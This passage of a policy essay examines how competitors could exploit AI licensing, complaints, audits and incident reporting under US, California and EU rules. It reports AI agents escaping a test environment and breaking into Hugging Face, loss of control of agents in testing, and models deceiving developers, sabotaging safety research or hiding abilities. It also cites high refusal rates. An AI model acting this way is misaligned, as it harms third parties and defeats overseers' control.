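Elm has to raise money, merge or leave the market. Cedar doesn't necessarily benefit, because even if it took over all of Elm's business at the same margin, it would gain $16 million, less than it spends on the rule. Cedar comes out ahead only if the rule removes several companies like Elm, or if weaker competition lets Cedar raise its prices. A price rise of 0.1% would cover the cost if Cedar lost no customers, so Cedar could realistically profit this way.

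Legislators usually protect companies like Elm with a threshold. When the threshold is based on computing power, such as California's 10^26 operations, developers can estimate before training whether their models will cross it. But training methods improve, so a new model below the threshold can be as capable as older models above it. Computing power also doesn't show whether a developer can afford to comply.

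Revenue is a better guide to that. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes the same figure in an earlier federal draft. At $500 million, the $20 million cost in the example would be 4% of revenue. But under a revenue threshold, a start-up with rich investors and no sales could train a dangerous model and remain exempt.

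A third approach is to regulate whole companies based on how much they spend on research. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, presents this kind of threshold as a way to spare smaller developers. Such a threshold would cover well-funded start-ups, but companies would have some leeway in what spending they count as research.

Any threshold also lets competitors file complaints that a rival has crossed it. For example, SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates toward its $500 million threshold. A competitor could tell the attorney general that one of Elm's investors controls it and that their combined revenue exceeds that amount. If the attorney general agreed, Elm would face the full set of duties even though its own sales had not increased.

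### The executive order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409 of June 2 disclaims licensing and directed officials to design its voluntary framework by August 1. A developer may offer the government up to 30 days' access to a model and ask whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. It may also work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get the model early.

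An earlier draft would have asked for access up to 90 days before release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Officials use a classified testing process to identify covered models, which are those with especially advanced cybersecurity capabilities. Neither a developer nor a competitor that wants to accuse it of crossing the threshold can therefore work out exactly where the threshold is.

Within four weeks of the order, the government had restricted models from two leading developers. After the June export controls took Anthropic's models off the market, OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a few government-vetted organizations. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the release under pressure from the administration and said such a process should not become the long-term default.

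The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order created an involuntary licensing system in practice, and cites both cases as proof. The Center for American Progress, usually well to the left of the foundation, also calls the system de facto licensing and "voluntary" in name only. Just Security counters that the order creates no permit requirement, that the president could not have created one without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt.

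Just Security is right about the order, but the government used export controls against Fable 5 instead. A developer that sued over such a restriction might win too late to save a launch. It may also prefer not to sue officials whose goodwill it needs for the next model. Anyone deciding whether to release a model has to take this into account, so "licensing" seems a fair description of the effect, if not of the law.

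For competitors, the informal version has some advantages over a real licence. An objector at the FCC has to swear to its facts and send them to the applicant, but someone who warns the White House about a model does not have to do either, and the developer may never learn what the warning contained. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* in October that the administration still had not published its framework, so it was unclear even which models were covered. Under this informal process, influence depends heavily on contacts. Amazon's chief executive could raise his concerns directly with senior officials, whereas a university laboratory with the same evidence might struggle to get a meeting.

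The order may still have laid the foundation for a better system. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a workable mandatory system would need a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities. Such a benchmark would also let officials check a competitor's claim against their own measurements.

### The proposals before Congress

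Three federal bills would replace this arrangement with written rules, and Anthropic has circulated a draft of its own. None of these proposals is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system, and let the government block dangerous models. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

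Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. It is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing system, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organizations would do the testing. A regulator would keep a model off the market by doing nothing, unless the law treated a lack of response as approval.

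The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, promises developers "due process" and describes the emergency power as one for serious and immediate dangers.

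Under the draft, the secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months, or about three generations of models. In that period, a competitor's warning could lead to an emergency halt before officials had federal standards to judge the model against. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a model broke into a competitor's systems, the competitor might be able to sue over a real injury.

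The July version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act required large developers to register, publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year, according to her office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Redacted audit reports would be made public and sent to the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the act a "visibility bill at heart", with an emergency power attached. The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, relies on independent verifiers, and lets the government block dangerous models. Developers apparently would not need a regulator's consent before release.

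The July version would also have overridden some state laws. Representative Scott Peters supported it partly because it would replace a "fifty-state patchwork" with uniform rules. Uniform rules matter most to small developers. If three states each imposed separate requirements that cost every developer $20 million, Elm would spend 30% of its revenue on compliance and Cedar would spend 0.3%. The revised bill lets states go further, which removes some of that protection.

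Anthropic's draft bill became public when Politico published it on October 16. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials did nothing, the developer could release it. A competitor who wanted to block a rival's release would have to convince officials, who would then have to convince a judge, so weak warnings would do little harm. But a true warning about a serious danger that was not yet imminent wouldn't stop a release either, and safety advocates called the draft too weak.

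| Proposal | What has to happen before release | Likely effect of official silence |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The regulator approves the model | The model stays off the market |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators test the model | An unfinished test could hold up the model |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | No approval, but the government can block a dangerous model | The developer can probably release the model |
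| Anthropic's draft | No approval, but the government can ask a court to block the model | The developer can release the model |

Hashim and colleagues don't mention any right for competitors to object under the three federal bills, or any deadline for the regulator's decision. Competitors could still be able to sue. In *Association of Data Processing Service Organizations v. Camp* (1970), the Supreme Court let data-processing companies challenge a federal ruling that allowed banks to compete with them, although no statute named them as people who could sue. An AI developer challenging a competitor's approval would have to show that its interest was arguably among those the safety law protects, which could be difficult. The approval would normally stay in force unless a judge suspended it.

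Under MONITOR, a competitor may be able to delay a rival's model without any formal right to object. If the model cannot go on sale until an official approves it, a letter from the competitor raising a plausible doubt gives the official a reason to wait. The FDA's experience suggests that officials who fear blame for an unsafe product will often wait.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a framework that instead allows release by default. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the Commerce Department, would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it. The developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline, so a competitor would gain little by slowing the evaluation. The institute worries that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staffing, since an overworked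 agency would let models through untested.

### Do leading developers want rules that shut others out?

Much of the opposition to these proposals comes from people who think the leading developers are behind them. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was hurting start-ups. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that he again alleged regulatory capture when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed new federal legislation in November 2026. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar charge in 2023 against the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues more generally that a licensing system can become a barrier that protects established companies, whatever its founders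 intended.

The critics can point to May 2023, when ChatGPT dominated the market and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful models. The example of Cedar and Elm shows why a large developer could afford to comply with such a rule more easily than a small one. Large developers might therefore benefit from licensing, but a company that sincerely feared its own technology would also ask for it.

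In October 2025, Amodei replied to Sacks that Anthropic had supported SB 53, which exempts smaller companies from its main duties. He added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so it would lose by harming them. The exemption is good evidence against the claim that SB 53 was meant to crush start-ups. The point about customers is weaker, because most start-ups that buy Claude are not training frontier models to compete with it.

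The developers' lobbying also doesn't fit a single plan. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's stricter SB 1047 in 2024, although they could have afforded it better than almost anyone. Anthropic's leaked draft doesn't fit the usual capture story either, because a weak law with few fixed costs shuts out hardly anyone. It would still suit a large developer that wanted to avoid stricter rules, particularly since the draft would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was imprecise and promised to rewrite it.

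Amodei's November proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is harder to judge. It calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. It also suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic would have to obey these rules too, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had all backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. But established companies could agree because they see the same danger or because they share an interest in keeping newcomers out.

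The effect of the wait would depend on how the law defined "much stronger". If each developer had to wait whenever its new model greatly improved on its own last one, a newcomer catching up would wait as often as the leader, and the leader would keep its advantage. If only models well beyond anything already available triggered the wait, the leader would do most of the waiting while its competitors caught up. A leading developer that wanted to shut competitors out would have little reason to propose the second version.

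## Complaints, audits and the groups that file them

A complaint tends to do less harm per day than an objection to a licence, because a developer can normally keep selling its model during an investigation. But complaints are easier to make. A competitor can write to a European regulator or an American attorney general, or pay someone else to complain, and in some countries it can go straight to court.

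### Which authorities have to respond

One of the EU AI Act's three complaint routes is Article 85. It lets any person or company with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act complain to a *market surveillance authority*, a national agency that checks products already on sale. The agency must take the complaint into account, but the Act sets no deadline and doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision. Under EU privacy law, by contrast, a complainant who hears nothing from a privacy regulator for three months can take the regulator to court.

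These national agencies mostly supervise products that use AI. Only the European Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. A competitor that thinks Google tested Gemini badly therefore has to persuade the Commission to act.

Article 89 of the EU AI Act gives *downstream providers*, companies that build AI systems on a model, the right to complain about model providers. The complaint must set out the facts, the rule and the reasons for thinking the provider broke it. The obvious use is by customers, such as a medical software company that cannot get the technical documents the Act entitles it to. But the Act's definition of a downstream provider includes a company that builds on its own model, and Article 89 doesn't require the complaint to be about the complainant's supplier. Read literally, it would let OpenAI complain about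 Gemini because OpenAI builds ChatGPT on its own models. The Commission could reply that the article exists to protect customers.

Under Article 90, a scientific panel of experts, who must be independent of AI providers, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. A competitor cannot issue an alert, but it can send evidence to the panel, which decides whether to issue one.

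None of these routes triggers an automatic stay. After a complaint or an alert, the Commission may do nothing, or it may demand documents, test the model, or ask the provider to fix, restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a provider that refuses. In antitrust cases, a complainant can challenge the Commission's refusal to act, as the directory publisher ITT Promedia did. The AI Act doesn't give complainants that right, and it leaves the detailed procedure for fines to separate Commission rules.

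California's attorney general represents the public rather than the complainant, and doesn't have to investigate a complaint or give reasons. This discretion protects developers from weak complaints, but it can also leave a true warning unanswered.

| Route | Who can use it | What the authority must do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone | Take the complaint into account |
| AI Act, Article 89 | Companies that build on a model | Receive a reasoned complaint; no deadline in the Act |
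| AI Act, Article 90 | The scientific panel | Nothing specific, but it may investigate |
| California attorney general | Anyone | Nothing specific |
| Unfair competition suit in Germany | Competitors, among others | Decide the case |

### Suing a competitor directly

In some EU countries, a company can sue a competitor for breaking a law that protects other people. The leading case began when a German pharmacist sued a competitor who sold medicines on Amazon under the name Lindenapotheke. The pharmacist said the competitor was collecting customers' health data without their explicit consent, which would break EU privacy law. He asked the court to stop the sales until customers could give that consent.

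EU privacy law gives remedies to people whose data a company misuses, but it doesn't mention competitors. In October 2024 the EU Court of Justice held that national law may let competitors sue over privacy breaches. It reasoned that such suits would help protect customers and could prevent many breaches. In March 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled for the competitor that had brought the case.

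Competitors may also be able to sue over breaches of the AI Act, but the law is unsettled. German unfair competition law covers breaches of rules that are meant at least partly to regulate how companies behave in the market. The AI Act's duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot looks like such a rule. The duty to assess systemic risk is less clearly one, because it protects the public at large. A developer could also argue that German courts can't enforce duties that the Act reserves for the Commission. The existence of privacy regulators didn't block the pharmacist's suit, but those regulators lack exclusive powers like the Commission's over model providers. A suit over a missing chatbot label therefore seems more likely to succeed than one over a failure to assess systemic risk.

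German courts can issue an interim injunction within days or weeks, so a successful application could do much more damage than a letter to the Commission. But even an applicant that acted in good faith must compensate the other side if the injunction turns out to have been unjustified from the start.

Suppose Larch, one of the two imaginary developers from the antitrust example, obtains an order that keeps Birch's model off the German market for 18 days. Larch gains $2 million a day, or $36 million in total, while Birch loses $10 million a day, or $180 million. If a court later found the order unjustified, Larch would owe Birch the $180 million, so Larch loses money on average if the chance of that ruling is above 20%. Birch doesn't have to prove that Larch had a bad motive. The need to prove this is why compensation deters so weakly elsewhere.

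Letting competitors enforce the law has also caused problems in Germany, where some companies and lawyers made a business of sending warning letters over trivial breaches and charging the recipients for the legal work. In 2020 the legislature tightened the rules against claims made mainly to collect fees and stopped competitors from recovering the cost of warning letters about many minor online breaches.

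American companies can already sue competitors over false advertising. In *POM Wonderful v. Coca-Cola* (2014), the Supreme Court let POM sue over a juice label it considered misleading, even though the FDA regulated such labels and only the government could enforce the FDA's rules. A developer that falsely advertised that its model had passed an outside safety test could face a similar suit.

Private plaintiffs who have lost money or property can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which can treat a breach of another statute as unfair competition. Only the attorney general can collect SB 53's penalties, but a competitor that had lost sales might use that law to seek an order making a developer follow its published framework. A court could well refuse, reasoning that the legislature wanted to leave enforcement to the attorney general.

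### How a competitor could misuse an audit

Most complainants know only what a developer has published, but an auditor can see much more. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues, would give outside auditors deep, secure access to private information so they could check developers' safety claims.

A developer's competitor could benefit from an audit if the auditor depends on that competitor. Under Illinois's audit requirement, the developer chooses its own auditor, so it will avoid anyone it knows to be close to a competitor. A more likely problem is a tie that the developer doesn't know about or that develops later. Suppose Birch pays an auditor $3 million a year, and the auditor hopes to win a $20 million contract from Birch's competitor Larch. The auditor has a reason to be hard on Birch even if Larch never asks. Birch's money also gives the auditor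 a reason to be lenient, which regulators usually worry about more. Excluding everyone who has worked with any frontier developer would remove both incentives, but it would also exclude many of the people who know how to do these audits.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. They relaxed some safeguards outside the models for the tests and published their findings in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini reasoning models behaved as well as its own or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one set of tests for made-up facts, while OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes.

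The exercise shows that competitors can examine each other's models and publish unwelcome results about their own products. But both companies had agreed to it, each could criticize the other, and no official was going to act on the results. They might have behaved differently if a bad score could have stopped a launch.

Competitors also need permission to test a model in this way. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms of service. It promised to keep allowing safety tests, but a less cooperative developer could use similar terms to keep out a competitor looking for dangerous flaws.

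An audit report could also leak, revealing a launch date, an unusual training method or an unfixed flaw. Competitors would like to know all of these, and hackers would like to know about the flaw. A company could also start a legal dispute to get the material directly.

A Texas court recently dealt with a demand of this kind in a lawsuit rather than an audit. Elon Musk's companies X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI, alleging that Apple's decision to build only ChatGPT into the iPhone had unlawfully shut out xAI's chatbot, Grok. They asked for OpenAI's source code, saying they needed it to show that Apple could have integrated Grok. OpenAI had already handed over technical descriptions of the relevant software interfaces, and it offered to agree that neither side would use source code as evidence.

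In *X Corp. and X.AI LLC v. Apple Inc., et al.* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas refused the plaintiffs' request for the code. Magistrate Judge Hal Ray held that the code was irrelevant to whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok. He would have refused even if it had been relevant, because the plaintiffs had not first tried to get what they needed from less sensitive evidence. He said the code would be "of great interest" to them, but made no finding that they wanted it for commercial reasons. The court later refused to add Jan Leike, OpenAI's former head of alignment, to the people whose records OpenAI had to search, according to 9to5Mac. Leike had left for Anthropic in 2024.

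An auditor could follow the same order, starting with summaries and asking for more only if the summaries leave a question unanswered. But some safety questions require the sensitive material itself. For instance, a summary cannot prove that a developer has secured its model weights.

A competitor can also turn a disputed audit finding into a complaint. Suppose an auditor checks 40 promises in a developer's framework, and each has an independent 5% chance of producing a finding that the developer disputes. The chance of at least one such finding is about 87%, so most published audits would give competitors something to quote. A competitor could also quote selectively, for example by presenting Claude's 70% refusal rate as proof that the model was useless. An attorney general who received only the complaint would not know that the refusals also meant Claude made up fewer facts.

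### The Midas Project and GPT-5.3-Codex

One of the first public accusations under SB 53 came from a watchdog group and depended on how to read one phrase. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) says that OpenAI treated the model as a "High" cybersecurity risk under its safety framework as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model could automate serious cyberattacks.

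The Midas Project, a small nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said this classification triggered a duty OpenAI had ignored. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework required special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

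OpenAI replied that it needed the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in its tests. The company admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

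The Midas Project answered that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity in the rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which worked on SB 53, said the framework didn't look ambiguous to him.

The dispute contains two questions. The first is whether the framework required the safeguards even if the model lacked long-range autonomy, which anyone can examine by reading OpenAI's published documents. The second is whether the model had that autonomy. Answering that properly would take OpenAI's private test results or new tests by someone else, so a complainant's funding matters more for the second question.

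California has not publicly answered either question. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. In July, agents running on newer OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, then returned to the February dispute. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that the model behind the hack "clearly has long-range autonomy". That doesn't prove that a weaker model had it five months earlier, but it suggests that the missing safeguards were worth asking about.

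Johnston also thought that the models in the July attack had probably reached OpenAI's highest risk level, "Critical", at which the company had promised to halt development. But he acknowledged that the wording left room for doubt, which at least suggests that he wanted more than publicity. The threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the models might not have exploited the most severe kind.

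California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and ordered OpenAI to hand over evidence in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16 under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards and withheld details from investigators. It also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

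*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified. There is no public sign that the suit grew out of the Midas Project's accusation. Bonta filed it nine months after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, when OpenAI was already selling newer models.

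### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI suspected that competitors were behind some of its critics. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now owns a competitor, had sued to stop it from becoming a for-profit company, and several advocacy groups opposed the same change. In 2025 OpenAI used that lawsuit to send the groups *subpoenas*, legal demands for documents. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven recipients, all of which had criticized the company.

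OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary told the San Francisco Standard that the groups kept avoiding saying who funded them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. She said the company wanted to know whether their backers held stakes in its competitors. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, pointed out that Encode had quickly filed a brief supporting Musk without fully disclosing its funding.

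The groups denied any link to Musk. Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode, had not been behind SB 53 and had never spoken to the group. Johnston said he would gladly have answered a simple question about Musk's money, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. His group had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year. The San Francisco Foundation said it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025).

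Some of OpenAI's evidence was very thin. It suspected a connection between Musk and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity partly because the group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The elderly couple who owned the house said they had named the company after the street, which used to be called Tesla Street.

The blogger thezvi, a fierce critic of OpenAI's conduct, reproduces in *OpenAI #15* the nine requests to Encode that Kwon published. Several are what one would expect from a company looking for Musk's influence. They cover any role he had in founding Encode, any money he gave it, and any coordination with him, Meta or the Future of Life Institute, another AI safety nonprofit. Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, so OpenAI had some reason to include it.

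Other requests went much further. OpenAI asked for the name of every Encode funder, with dates and amounts, and for all documents about SB 53 or its possible effect on the company. The legislature was still debating the bill. Calvin said OpenAI was using the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Kwon replied that lawyers normally start with broad requests and then negotiate, and that the rest of the subpoena made clear that its target was Musk. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53.

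Kwon's account is plausible for the requests about Musk, but less so for the requests for documents about SB 53 that had nothing to do with him. But OpenAI did not pursue everything it had asked for. Calvin said the company never answered Encode's objection to handing over private communications, and Kwon said the period for collecting evidence had closed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered. OpenAI may have routinely asked for more than it expected to get, or the demand may have already served its purpose, so the requests alone don't establish a motive.

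The court was sceptical of the scale of OpenAI's demands in the Musk case. In August 2025 a judge said she was reconsidering her decision to let the company investigate Musk's attempt to buy it, after seeing how much it was trying to collect "through this opening". Koenig (2025) reports in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that a magistrate judge then blocked further requests about Musk's $97.4 billion offer and any involvement by Meta, at least for the time being. This bears on the parts of the subpoenas about the offer and Meta, but doesn't settle whether OpenAI was entitled to the groups' donor lists or their messages about SB 53.

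The groups still suffered process harm. Encode, which had three employees, found lawyers who worked for free, and Calvin said this saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. A $20,000 legal bill would have used more than a quarter of a year's budget for a group with Johnston's income. Johnston also told Field that every insurer he approached afterwards refused to cover him, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Even Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that "this doesn't seem great", although he agreed that Musk was out to get the company.

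### The supermarkets behind the protests against Walmart

American supermarket chains have secretly funded opposition to a competitor, as OpenAI suspected its own competitors of doing. In June 2010 Ann Zimmerman reported in the Wall Street Journal that chains including Safeway and Supervalu had paid the Saint Consulting Group to fight new Walmart stores. Saint's staff went into towns under false names, organized residents against the store, and arranged lawyers for them, often without the residents knowing that a supermarket chain was paying.

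The developers of two Illinois shopping centres, where Walmart was to be the main tenant, later sued Supervalu and Saint. In 2017 the Seventh Circuit held that *Noerr-Pennington* immunity protected the campaigns. The supermarkets had used front complainants and won, as the railroads had in 1961.

The evidence in the Walmart case was much stronger than anything OpenAI has made public. Internal documents and former employees connected the money to particular campaigns. OpenAI's public evidence consisted of a brief supporting Musk, a shared opposition to its restructuring, and a street name. People who agree with a competitor may have reached that view independently, especially if they had criticized the company for years.

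Supermarkets secretly funded opposition to Walmart, but the residents who opposed it had real concerns about traffic and local shops. An official who discovered the funding would still have had to assess the effect on traffic.

### Should complainants name their funders?

The best argument for disclosure is that officials need to know whether several complaints are independent. Suppose five groups each report that a model helps users make a biological weapon, and each group's test has a 10% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000. If Larch paid all five groups to repeat the results of a single test, the chance is one in ten, and an official who doesn't know about the payments will be far too confident in the complaints.

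Disclosure would also let a developer check accusations like OpenAI's without subpoenaing its critics. If asked only who paid for its brief, Encode could have answered in one sentence.

The argument against disclosure rests on cases where donors had good reason to be afraid. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing a civil rights organization to reveal its members, who had previously lost jobs and faced threats when their names came out. An AI engineer who gives money to a watchdog might fear for their career, and a start-up might fear losing access to a model it needs. If these donors stop giving, the watchdogs most likely to disappear are small ones that no competitor funds, since a competitor could easily replace the lost donations.

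California used to require charities to give the attorney general the names of their major donors, as a way to detect fraud. The state promised to keep the names confidential but accidentally left nearly 2,000 donor forms on the internet. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement 6–3 because it covered tens of thousands of charities, while the state rarely used the forms to start investigations. A promise of confidentiality is therefore unlikely to reassure donors or save a broad disclosure rule in court.

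A narrower question would probably have a better chance. Federal appeals courts require outside groups that submit briefs to say whether anyone else contributed money specifically for the brief, and the FDA asks a similar question about petitions. These disclosures don't cover the group's other donors. Such a question would have exposed the supermarkets, which paid for particular campaigns, if Saint and its lawyers had answered truthfully.

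It would miss a competitor that gave a group $500,000 for general expenses and trusted the group to complain anyway. It would also miss wealthy people who own shares in a competitor, whom O'Leary seemed to have in mind. Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021 and is also a major donor to AI safety work. Someone who worries about AI might well do both, so his shares are no evidence that he directs anyone's complaints. A rule broad enough to catch every possible conflict of interest would cast suspicion on many honest groups and require almost as much information as OpenAI's subpoenas did.

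## Incident reports made by or about competitors

A company can report an incident by telling an authority that a competitor's model has done harm or come close to it, without showing that the competitor broke a rule. California has had an official channel for such reports since January 2026, but officials learned of the year's two best-known incidents in other ways. Amazon's chief executive raised the flaw in Fable 5 on a call with the White House, and a company went to law enforcement after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

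### California's reporting channel

SB 53 requires the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) to collect reports of *critical safety incidents*. There are four kinds:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually come about;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a model's weights that causes death or bodily injury;
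- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

A frontier developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public may also report incidents through the same confidential website, which Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center links to.

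According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, a report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a short description, and must state whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The statute doesn't require OES to ask for evidence or the name of the person reporting, or to ask whether that person works for a competitor.

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) must review incident reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. The law gives it no power to suspend a model. OES and the attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, OES must publish an anonymized summary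 every year. In November 2026, Singer and colleagues still listed how to sort incident information among the design choices facing the state.

### What a competitor could do with the channel

A competitor could file a false report about a rival's model itself. SB 53's ban on misleading statements wouldn't apply, because it covers what developers say about their own models. But a false report to OES would do little damage on its own, because the office can ignore it and cannot take the model off the market. The report would do more harm if OES forwarded it to a federal agency that could act quickly.

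The competitor could also tell customers or journalists that it had filed a report, since confidentiality restricts what the state releases but not what the filer says. The accused developer couldn't get the report through a public records request, so it might have to deny an allegation it had never read.

A competitor could also use what a developer reports about itself. Large developers must send OES a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries could reveal what a company is building before it announces anything. The records exemption keeps competitors from getting them through a records request, but it doesn't by itself prevent someone from demanding them in a lawsuit, as xAI demanded OpenAI's source code. Readers of the annual summary may also be able to guess which developer had an unusual incident,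 because there are so few large developers.

Voluntary disclosures are easier to use against a company because anyone can quote them. In August 2026, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to stop certain hacking tests, in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). Their evidence included OpenAI's public description of those tests, in which it admitted turning off some safeguards. The attorneys general had good reason to quote this, but a competitor could have quoted the same passages to OpenAI's customers.

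### The penalty for better detection

A developer that monitors its models closely will find more incidents to report. Suppose Birch's models cause 30 incidents a year and Birch detects 20% of them, while Larch's models cause 10 and Larch detects 90%. Birch reports six incidents and Larch reports nine. Larch looks 50% worse, although it had a third as many incidents. If Larch cut its monitoring to Birch's level, it would report only two.

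SB 53 does little to correct this, because the 15-day reporting period starts only when a developer discovers an incident. A large developer's safety framework must describe how it identifies incidents, but the developer decides how thoroughly to look for them.

Incident counts can be misleading when companies differ in how they learn of incidents, as American crash reporting shows. In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving driverless cars and driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human watches the road. By May 2022, Tesla had reported 273 driver-assistance crashes and Honda 90, although Honda had several times as many cars with such systems on American roads. Tesla's cars send data to the company over mobile networks, whereas Honda relied largely on customer reports.

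These counts don't show whose system was safer. NHTSA warned that it had not adjusted them for the number of cars or the distance they had travelled, and that some companies were better able to learn about crashes than others. Tesla's drivers may also have used the system more often, or in riskier ways.

In December 2024, Reuters reported that Tesla considered the crash-reporting rule unfair because its better data made it look responsible for more than its share of crashes. Advisers to President-elect Trump had recommended ending the rule. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was one of Trump's biggest donors, but Reuters could not determine whether he had influenced the recommendation. Tesla's complaint was reasonable, but abolishing the rule would also have hidden any real problem with its cars.

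NHTSA kept the order but narrowed it in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report serious crashes. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a car needed towing, and operators of driverless cars can leave out crashes that cause only slight damage. Leaving out minor crashes reduces the penalty on companies that monitor their cars well, since even a company with poor data will usually hear about a death from the police or a lawyer. But companies must still report driver-assistance crashes in which an airbag inflates, and Tesla's cars can report those automatically.

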